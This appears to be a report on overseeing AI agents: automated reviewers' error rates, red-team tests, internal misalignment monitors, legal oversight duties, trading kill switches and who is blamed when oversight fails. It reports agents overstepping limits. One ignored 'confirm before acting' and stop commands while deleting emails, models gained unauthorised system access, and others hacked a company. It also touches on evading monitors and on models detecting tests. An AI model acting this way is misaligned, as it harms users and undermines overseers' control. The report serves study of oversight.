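A reviewer's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. Reducing one usually increases the other. In Anthropic's tests, the quick first stage missed 6.6% of real overreach and flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. On the 125 difficult actions Turan collected, a language model could catch every harmful action only by flagging nearly all the safe ones.

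Anthropic's 17% figure comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

Outside organisations have also tested auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation working with Anthropic, inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic fixed the weaknesses this exposed, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 720 times per model to hijack agents with instructions hidden in material they read. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. This is only weak evidence for the reviewer, because an average of just 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The safeguards made a large difference with OpenAI's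 GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 6% when it ran with the sandbox and automated reviewer.

*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the technical website BestHub's summary of a stress test, reports a much less favourable result. The testers varied how many objects a task could affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones. Some of the misses were actions that auto mode doesn't send to its reviewing model, but it still missed 70% of the unauthorised actions that it should send.

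| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real overreach by Claude Code | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Apollo Research, invented attacks, after the fixes | 7% | Not reported |
| Trębacz and colleagues, invented overreach by Codex | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Stress test summarised by BestHub | 81% | 19.8% |

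The difference between 7% and 81% is too large for a deployer to assume that any one number from the table applies to its own agents. The tests used different tasks, software versions and definitions of a harmful action.

The tests above also all concern coding and similar technical work, where the main worry is that an agent exceeds its instructions. The invented hiring agent's most likely mistake is to follow its instructions badly. The recruiter told it to reject everyone outside the top ten, and *Running Codex safely* says OpenAI's reviewer can approve even high-risk actions if the user has sufficiently authorised them, so a similar reviewer might approve the rejections. A reviewer built like auto mode wouldn't receive the text of the job application. It might stop the agent from emailing the applicant list to the wrong company, but it would have no way to notice that someone with ten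 years' experience had scored 38. For that, the employer would need a program that reads the application and assesses it again, and these tests don't measure how well that would work.

### What 10,000 actions a day leave for the person

Suppose a deployer's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and the reviewer flags suspicious actions for a person to decide. Two formulas give the person's workload:

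harmful actions flagged = harmful actions × (1 − miss rate)

false alarms = harmless actions × false-alarm rate

With auto mode's 17% miss rate and 0.4% false alarm rate, the person receives 8.3 harmful actions and 40 false alarms. The table also gives results for the quick first stage alone and for the stress test's rates. It assumes 33 seconds per decision, the median time with the best display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

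| Error rates used | Harmful actions flagged | Harmful actions missed | False alarms | Harmful share of flags | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, both stages | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% | 27 minutes |
| Auto mode, first stage only | 9.3 | 0.7 | 849 | 1.1% | 7.9 hours |
| Stress test | 1.9 | 8.1 | 1,978 | 0.1% | 18 hours |

The first stage alone catches one more harmful action a day, but checking its flags is a full-time job instead of half an hour's work, and 99 of every 100 are false. The share of flags that are real also depends on how common harmful actions are. If only one of the 10,000 were harmful, the two-stage reviewer would still raise 40 false alarms, and about one flag in 49 would be real. Experiments suggest that people do badly when real problems are that rare.

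The person can also let through harmful actions that the software flagged. Participants in Yan's automated-review group refused 54% of the overreach that the software referred to them. At that rate, the person would stop only 4.5 of the 8.3 flagged harmful actions, whereas a program that blocked everything it flagged would stop all of them. Blocking works well for coding agents, because they usually need only one retry after a false alarm. It works less well for an agent that books hospital appointments. Wrongly blocking an action can hurt a patient, so somebody has to be able to release it.

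The remaining 1.7 harmful actions are among the roughly 9,950 that the reviewer let through. Checking a random tenth of these would take the person about nine hours a day and find one harmful action every six days. Planting test cases would be a much less time-consuming way to estimate the miss rate, but it wouldn't find the real misses.

Asking people to approve everything the software has already passed may not help much either. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Using both checks would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. More attentive reviewers could catch more, but they would have to read every request.

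Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found that 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, an AI model graded the sessions, and users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

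### What developers and evaluators think of the monitors

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, but those configured for US health-privacy rules still started with manual approval.

AI companies also monitor the agents they use internally for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. In much of this monitoring, software reviews what the agents have already done. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as now the main oversight of such agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before the human response.

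One reason to use software for checking is the amount of material. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. A first automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth, which Anthropic found only while gathering files for an outside evaluator. The company then ran a simple scan over 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Reading all 481 million transcripts at a minute each would have taken people about eight million hours. But the first search missed the fourth incident because nobody had included its transcripts, a mistake that even a perfectly accurate reviewer can't correct.

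In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that monitors which read a model's output and written reasoning may catch less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is developing monitors that examine a model's internal activity instead. Anthropic already uses some of these, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

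Outside evaluators have been cautious too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, assessed Anthropic's monitoring in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitors and found several new weaknesses, which they describe in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*.

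Test results may also be a poor guide to everyday behaviour, because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

These judgments mostly concern rare and possibly deliberate misbehaviour by very capable models, which is harder to detect than a refund to the wrong card. They aren't a reason for an employer to avoid automated reviewers, but the employer would struggle to argue that a purchased monitor removes the need for an overseer when the companies that build such monitors don't rely on them alone.

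### Does automated checking satisfy the law?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that "natural persons" can effectively oversee a high-risk system, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to such persons. Colorado's Act requires an individual to carry out a meaningful human review. So a program can't be the overseer or the reviewer under these laws, however accurate it is. The dispute is about how much of the work a program may do for the person in that role.

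The case for letting software select what the overseer sees starts with the wording of Article 14, which requires suitable interface tools but does not require a person to see every action. The Act's recitals also refer to mechanisms that guide and inform the overseer about whether, when and how to intervene, and an automated reviewer arguably does this. Without one, a person overseeing 10,000 actions a day would have to watch a log that nobody can follow, and that is unlikely to be more effective.

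The opposing argument is that a person who sees only what software selects isn't overseeing the system. At the rates above, the overseer can correct the 40 false alarms but never learns of the 1.7 misses. Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to monitor the system for anomalies and stay aware of automation bias, and assuming a decision is sound because the software didn't flag it can be a form of that bias. If the reviewing software uses the same language model as the hiring agent, it may misread unusual careers in the same way and leave those errors unflagged.

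| Arrangement | Enough if software may choose what the overseer sees? | Enough if the overseer must see more? |
|---|---|---|
| Software allows or blocks every action and nobody oversees it | No | No |
| A trained person decides the flagged actions and sees nothing else | Yes, if the remaining risk is acceptable | No |
| The person also samples unflagged actions, can open any record, and can change the limits or stop the agent | Yes | Probably |
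| A person reads every application and decides, while software points out possible mistakes | Yes | Yes |

The text seems to support using software to select cases, but not limiting the overseer to those cases. Somebody who can't see unflagged actions can't monitor for the anomalies that the software misses. The third arrangement is therefore the safest for a deployer that can't review everything. No authority has decided the point yet.

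Under some rules, a check by software doesn't count as human involvement. In the EU's two-person check for biometric matches, a program can't be one of the two people. Under the GDPR, if the hiring agent rejects an applicant and the email goes out after the automated reviewer flags nothing, the decision is still based solely on automated processing. This arrangement would not count as human involvement in California either.

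In Colorado, selecting cases for review is less of a problem because the applicant's request brings the case to the reviewer, but the ban on help from ADMT limits what software may do during the review. A program that rates whether the rejection was right would probably also be ADMT, because it processes personal data and produces a recommendation about a person. An automated reviewer also wouldn't help an employer rebut the presumption that a score influenced the decision, because the rebuttal depends on what a human decision-maker read.

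### What a deployer would have to document

Neither law contains a list of records for automated reviewers, but a deployer that relies on one would need evidence that its overseer is still effective. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that AI companies support specific claims about their monitors, including that they cover all internal uses, can detect the behaviour in question and can themselves be trusted. An employer with hiring agents could adapt these:

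- **Coverage:** which of the agent's 1,210 actions the program checks, and why the others don't need it. In OpenAI's illustration, the reviewer never examines 93% of actions.
- **Detection:** the miss and false-alarm rates on the employer's own job applications, with the date and the model version.
- **Trust:** whether the reviewer uses the same model as the agent, who can change its settings, and what happens when it stops working.

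The employer would also need records showing who chose the threshold for flagging an action, what risk they accepted, how many flagged and unflagged cases the overseer opened, how long each took, and what changed after a miss. For a review in Colorado, the records should cover each element of meaningful human review and show that no ADMT assisted the reviewer.

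## Can an agent be stopped and its actions undone in time?

An overseer who spots a harmful action still has to stop the agent before it does more damage, and then undo what it has done. Financial regulators have dealt with this problem for over a decade, because trading software sends orders faster than people can check them. Under their rules, software first checks orders against limits that people set.

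### Limits, alerts and a kill function

In algorithmic trading, software decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade this way to have controls at several points.

| When | What the firm must have |
|---|---|
| Before an order leaves | Automatic blocks on orders outside set price limits, on unusually large orders and on excessive numbers of messages |
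| After a set number of repeated executions | A throttle that switches the trading system off until a designated employee switches it back on |
| While the software trades | Real-time monitoring by the trader in charge and by an independent risk function, with alerts within five seconds |
| In an emergency | A "kill functionality" that immediately cancels any or all orders not yet executed |

The five-second deadline applies to the alert, while the person who receives it only has to respond "in a timely manner". The independent risk staff must be able to challenge the trader and must not report to the trader. This separates two roles that the recruiter holds in the hiring example.

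The kill function cancels orders that are still waiting but does not reverse completed trades. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so it can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

The US counterpart is the market access rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted in 2010 and published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011). Brokers with direct access to an exchange need controls designed to reject orders that would take the broker or a customer past a pre-set credit or capital limit, and orders that look erroneous or duplicated. The broker must have exclusive control over the financial controls, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

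SEC staff say in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a broker may rely on manual checks only if people handle the whole order by hand. If an electronic system helps to execute the trade, the broker must automate the pre-trade checks, so having a person approve each electronic order doesn't satisfy the rule. This is almost the reverse of the laws on hiring and credit, under which a program can't be the overseer. The staff also expect a broker to be able to explain why it chose each limit and how that limit meaningfully restricts its losses.

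### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost control of the program that sent its orders to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

| Date or time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a function called Power Peg but leaves its code on the servers |
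| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and doesn't retest the function |
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs new code in stages. A technician misses one of the eight servers, and no second technician checks the work |
| 1 August, 8:01 am | An internal system starts to email staff about a "Power Peg disabled" error. It sends 97 of these messages before trading opens |
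| 9:30 am | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending orders without counting what it has already bought or sold. Senior staff see large positions building up in one account |
| The next 45 minutes | Technicians look for the cause while the system keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven working servers, which makes those servers run Power Peg too |

The program turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 154 stocks. This left Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and about $3.15 billion of unwanted short sales (sales of shares it did not own). It lost more than $460 million on them. In October 2013 it agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of the loss, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

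The emails arrived about once a minute for an hour and a half. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The monitoring screen had no automatic alerts either. It didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

Even so, senior staff noticed the growing positions as soon as the market opened. The account that held them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes, so a connected limit could have stopped the trading almost at once.

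Knight's technicians spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing the problem. The firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it while it was still trading. A stop function is much more useful if staff have the authority to use it before they understand the problem.

Knight had missed an earlier chance to find the weakness. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data to generate live quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. The SEC also noted that Knight never compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it, a check that would have shown millions of orders leaving when only 212 had entered.

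### What supervisors have said about AI in trading

Supervisors have so far mostly applied existing rules to AI. In February, the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA (2026), issued a briefing on algorithmic trading, which recommends that national supervisors check how firms account for AI in their yearly self-assessments. Firms must also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. ESMA is concerned that many small adjustments to a model could add up to a large, untested change, which is also a problem for agents with memory.

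ESMA also distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A trader may not override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, or get round it by splitting an order into smaller ones. The firm can change the limit only after a review that involves its risk and compliance staff. A soft block is a warning at a lower threshold, and ESMA recommends that dismissing it should require a deliberate action, such as entering the order again. By this standard, a coding agent's approval request is a weak soft block, because one click dismisses it.

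According to the briefing, AI-based algorithmic trading does not currently count as high-risk under the AI Act. Even so, a trading agent already needs a kill function under the 2017 rules, while a hiring agent doesn't need the stop function in Article 14(4)(e) until December 2027.

FINRA, which oversees brokers in the US, confirms in its *GenAI* guidance that its existing rules apply to generative AI, and in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* it invites firms to report how they use agents. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats in the House of Representatives have asked the SEC for its view of agentic trading on retail platforms. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that Britain's central bank is exploring kill switches for AI trading.

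### What carries over from trading

Orders are easy to check because each has a price and a size, and a program can compare both with a limit before the order is sent. An agent's actions are more varied, but some of the controls on orders have close equivalents for agents.

| Trading control | Equivalent for the hiring agent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order size | No more than ten invitations for the vacancy | The wrong ten applicants |
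| Message limit | No more than 60 emails an hour | Wrong rejections that go out slowly |
| Execution throttle | A pause after every 50 rejections until a recruiter restarts the agent | Errors that the recruiter doesn't notice during the pause |
| Comparing what enters with what leaves | Exactly one outcome for each application | An applicant who receives one outcome, but the wrong one |
| Price limits | No good equivalent | Scores that are far too low |

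The throttle looks especially useful. The recruiter would have to restart the agent seven times to send all 390 rejections. If the agent had been misreading applications from the start and the recruiter noticed at the first pause, 50 people would have received a rejection instead of 390.

Price limits work only where there is a market price to compare against. A program can flag an order to buy at twice the current price as a probable mistake, but it can't check a job application's score this way because there is no published correct score.

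The damage differs too. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake and take a loss of a definite size, but an employer that emails its list of applicants to the wrong company can't take back the information.

### Agents that people stopped too late

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when told to. She noticed the problem while it was happening, so in that respect supervision worked. But the precaution and the command to stop were both instructions to the model, and nothing outside the model enforced them.

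Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of misused files, some of which help to explain such failures. In 38 of them, the model ignored an instruction it had received. In 28, the instruction was no longer in the text available to the model because the software had condensed a long session to save space. A user may therefore still be relying on a warning given at the start of the day after the model has lost access to it.

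Other agents did their damage in a single step. One tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, because the command line treats that character as shorthand for the directory. In another report, misplaced quotation marks in one command wiped an entire drive. A stop button is little help against a command like this, because there is no series of suspicious actions to interrupt. Another agent corrupted a settings file while installing software and then deleted the file, so the user lost all the server configurations and access tokens in it.

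Users could not always recover lost data. Among cases where the reports made the outcome clear, 31% were easy to reverse, for example with a version-control tool that keeps earlier copies of code. Another 29% took substantial effort to reverse, such as restoring backups. In the remaining 40%, the user permanently lost some or all of the data. The true share of permanent losses is probably lower, because people may be more likely to report them than losses they could reverse.

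Slow failures leave more time to react, but they are hard to stop because they can be hard to notice. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a second round of the experiment in which Claude ran a small office shop. With improved models and a second agent acting as "CEO", the shop did much better in Anthropic's own offices. But at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. To prevent this, somebody had to notice that the shop was losing money across many small transactions.

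Intervention can also work well, as it did when the agents translating Bun were discarding one another's work and Sumner made them stop doing so. The fault was visible and appeared within minutes, and the agents could redo the lost work.

### The case against stop functions and rollbacks

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that kill switches or rollbacks will be reliable for agents. A kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, so someone has to specify those events in advance. This is often impossible if an agent works on its own in unfamiliar situations. A rollback requires a clearly defined safe state to return to, and there may not be one after an irreversible action.

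The point about triggers is convincing when a trigger describes a particular event. Hall's *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* discusses a cyberattack in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company without any human instruction. Few deployers would have listed such an attack as an event to watch for.

But a trigger can also be a limit on a quantity, which works whatever causes the limit to be exceeded. Nobody at Knight foresaw that a function the firm had abandoned nine years earlier would start running again, but a limit on the firm's total positions would have caught this fault and many other unforeseen ones. A person who presses a stop button doesn't need a list of triggers either, although they need some sign that something is wrong.

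The objection is strongest when the harm doesn't change any number that somebody is watching. If the hiring agent marks down applicants who took career breaks, it will still send ten invitations and 390 rejections at the usual speed. An employer could track the share of rejected applicants who took career breaks, but only if it had already thought of the problem.

Knight's failure supports what Gardhouse and colleagues say about rollbacks. The technicians removed the new code from seven servers to return them to an earlier state, but that state contained the fault. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also leave things worse than before. Suppose an agent is moving a customer to a different flight, and its overseer stops it after it has cancelled the first booking but before it has made the second. The customer now has no flight, and the original seat may be gone.

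The EU's trading rules require a firm to be able to shut down its system without creating disorderly trading, and to have a way to manage the orders and positions that remain. A deployer could similarly decide in advance where its agent may stop, such as between one customer and the next, and have the software list any unfinished work for a person to complete.

### Ways to keep actions reversible

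Deployers can give people more time to cancel an agent's actions and limit how much the agent does in the meantime, even though they can't make every action reversible.

#### Delays

Delaying an agent's action leaves time to cancel it, much as a kill function can cancel an unexecuted order. Suppose the hiring agent produces six rejection emails a minute for 65 minutes, and the mail server holds each one for an hour. A recruiter who discovers a fault after 50 minutes can cancel every rejection, because none has been sent. If the recruiter discovers it after 65 minutes, 30 have gone out, but the recruiter can still cancel the other 360.

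The hour's delay helps only if someone checks the emails during it. Delays are also unsuitable for urgent actions. If an agent waited before blocking a stolen bank card, the thief could keep spending.

#### Spending caps

A spending cap limits the loss even if nobody knows the cause. It should apply to the running total as well as to each payment, as the US market access rule requires for credit and capital limits. Otherwise an agent could spend any amount through small payments.

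Suppose the refund shop normally pays small refunds worth €20,000 a day and caps them at €25,000. One day, 300 customers use a phrase that persuades the agent to pay them €90 each. If honest and dishonest requests arrive evenly, the shop reaches the cap a little over halfway through the day, when the agent has accepted about 160 of the dishonest ones. The money doesn't leave until the evening, so the overseers can still look for those refunds and cancel them, but honest customers have to wait. If only 30 customers use the phrase, the shop stays under the cap and has to rely on sampling.

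A cap also limits only what an agent spends. It would not stop the agent from giving away a games console already in stock, or from promising a customer compensation that the company must pay later. If the person who wants the work done can raise the cap with one click, it is only a soft block in ESMA's terms.

#### Reversible defaults

Deployers can make reversible actions the default. For example, an agent can move files to a recycling bin instead of deleting them, or mark an applicant as provisionally rejected and leave the email as a draft. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that follows this principle. It holds an agent's changes for review and takes snapshots so that the agent can go back if a command has an unexpected effect. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without the file system, and they needed less input from the user with it. At least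 for work on files, reversibility seems to have few drawbacks.

Restoring a snapshot doesn't help once information has left the computer. Leaks of secrets such as passwords made up 17% of the harmful operations in the reports. The file system therefore also controls access to sensitive files, sometimes by asking the user. The user must also eventually accept the held changes, and may do so as carelessly as people approve commands.

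#### Revocable credentials

Coding agents on a user's own computer generally run with that user's access rights, so it is hard to cut off the agent without also locking out the user. A deployer can instead give each agent its own account, with access keys that expire quickly and an overseer can cancel. The overseer could then cut off one agent in a fleet of 50 and let the others continue. In the case of the deleted emails, the researcher could have cancelled such a key to block further deletions at the mail service, whatever the agent did.

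ESMA expects investment firms to be able to suspend outsourced trading software without the supplier's consent or help. An employer that rents an AI hiring agent could ask for the same right in its contract.

Cancelling a key doesn't reverse anything the agent has already done. It also may not stop the work if the agent has found a second key or passed the work to another program with its own access. The deployer therefore needs a record of every key an agent can reach, including passwords stored in the files it is allowed to open.

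### Testing the stop before it is needed

Knight had reviewed its controls before August 2012. According to the SEC, its first assessment largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they functioned, but did not consider what would happen if the program that sent the orders malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the market access rule, which is weaker than certifying that its controls complied. An employer that records only that its agent has a stop button would likewise not have assessed what would happen if the agent malfunctioned.

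The EU's trading rules require firms to test their business continuity arrangements every year, including those for shutting down an algorithm. An employer could run a similar drill with its hiring agent by giving it old applications, redirecting its emails to a test address, and introducing a fault without warning the overseer. The employer would then measure how long the overseer takes to notice the fault, how long somebody takes to decide to stop the agent, and how long the agent takes to halt.

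Suppose these take ten minutes, four minutes and 30 seconds. At six emails a minute, the agent would send 87 wrong rejections. A stop button that worked instantly would prevent only three of them, while an alert that halved the time to notice would prevent 30.

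## Who is blamed when oversight fails?

If a hiring agent sends 87 wrong rejections before anybody stops it, the logs will show how long the recruiter overseeing it took to notice, but probably not who decided that one recruiter could watch 50 agents. Managers, investigators and journalists may therefore focus on the recruiter, who was the last person able to prevent the harm but may have had little control over what caused it.

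### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level. The operators relied on an indirect reading, concluded there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident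 mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. The stall warning stopped at the steepest angles and started again whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. French investigators gave several causes, including the crew's training and the feedback they got from the aircraft, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

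Elish also points out that an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly. When the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has done what the standard requires, so only the pilot can have failed. Article 14 of the AI Act could similarly leave the blame with a recruiter who didn't press the stop button. The provider can show that it built a working button and the employer can show that it appointed a trained recruiter, but the recruiter has nothing comparable to show.

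Sometimes people blame the machine instead. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer.

| Accident | What the operators knew | Did the system work as designed? | When the public heard | Whom the coverage blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | That something was wrong, but not what | Yes, but the design was poor | At once | The operators |
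| Flight 447 | Confusing and partly contradictory signals | Yes, once the sensors had frozen | At once | The pilots |
| Therac-25 | Almost nothing, apart from patients' reports of pain | No | Nearly two years after the first overdose | The machine |

Elish infers that blame is most likely to shift to the operator soon after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated the causes. By this reasoning, a recruiter is more likely to be blamed if an agent suddenly deletes the applicant database than if a statistician discovers two years later that the agent marked down older applicants. Elish chose the accidents to illustrate the concept, so they show that blame can shift to the operator but not how often it does. She also examines public perceptions, mainly in the US, rather than legal liability.

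### Experiments on shared blame

Oversight failures usually involve two mistakes, the system's error and a person's failure to catch it. Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how people judge such cases in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about hypothetical crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a person and a machine had killed a pedestrian. If only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether person or machine. If both had, they blamed the machine less.

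In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers and colleagues found that participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash. This is close to what Elish describes.

Both experiments were about cars. Most people have firm ideas about what a driver should do, but they may have weaker ideas about what a recruiter who oversees software should do. An experiment on AI agents could vary whether the overseer had eight seconds or eight minutes for each decision, and whether the overseer or the employer had set that limit.

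### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

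| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver could now see Herzberg |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a crash is imminent. By design, it does not brake hard just to soften an impact, and it leaves the emergency to the driver |
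| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer away |

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced the impact, although *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, questions whether anyone could reasonably have responded instantly. Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She had more control than the operators Elish's concept describes, so some of the blame was fair.

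The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired. Much of its criticism was of Uber, and three of the company's choices stand out:

- Uber switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own software was driving.
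- About five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars.
- It had cameras facing the drivers but rarely reviewed the footage. Infrequent checks still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in less than a year. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings.

Uber employed 254 drivers in Tempe at the time of the crash, so 18 is a large number for occasional checks, which suggests that managers could have foreseen the problem. The NTSB described Vasquez's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails.

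The consequences for the driver and the company were very different.

| Consequence | For Vasquez | For Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | A negligent homicide charge, then a guilty plea to endangerment and three years' supervised probation | No charges |
| Compensation | None reported | A settlement with Herzberg's family |
| Work | Suspension after the crash, then redundancy when Uber closed its Tempe operation | Suspension of its right to test in Arizona, and a nine-month halt to all road testing |
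| Publicity | News channels repeatedly showed footage of her looking down | Wide coverage of the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car |

In the days after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another county, where Polk (2019) found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Fortune (2019) reported that Polk wanted police to investigate the driver further. Prosecutors charged the driver, Vasquez, in September 2020, and she pleaded guilty in July 2023, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

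The crash cost Uber money, but the criminal case dealt only with the safety driver, the person nearest to the crash. The NTSB could not correct this in its report, because the agency does not assign fault and US law bars anyone from using its reports as evidence in a civil claim for damages.

### Does an oversight duty create a scapegoat?

Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, is concerned about a similar mismatch in public authorities that use AI. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises a podcast interview and her book chapter on Article 14. Fink describes civil servants who are formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions but lack the understanding or time to influence them. She says this sets them up for failure. Elish calls people in this position "liability sponges".

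Fink thinks human oversight can still be useful, and that it works best when an organisation defines the goal of oversight in advance and gives people tasks they can do well. In her view, people are not good at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy, but they can give an affected person a fair hearing. An employer that appoints a recruiter to hear rejected applicants should therefore judge the recruiter by those hearings, not by how many of the agent's errors went unnoticed elsewhere.

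Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law blog, argues more harshly that the AI Act presumes overseers have almost superhuman capacities. An ordinary person judged by that standard after an accident will nearly always fall short.

#### Liability, dismissal and reputation

The AI Act doesn't make the overseer liable for these failures. Its duties and fines apply to providers and deployers, and an employee who monitors an agent for an employer is neither. Colorado's law also places its duties on developers and deployers. In unusual cases, one person could be both deployer and overseer, such as a self-employed recruiter with a single agent. Other laws can still hold an individual responsible, as Arizona's criminal law did with Vasquez.

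An overseer can also lose their job or reputation without being legally liable. An employer often needs less proof to discipline someone than a court needs to convict them, and a news report may need even less. The opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) describes companies that dismiss senior staff and then rehire them as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. Contractors usually have less protection against dismissal than employees, so a company can end the contract and announce that it has dealt with the problem. Elish adds that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights.

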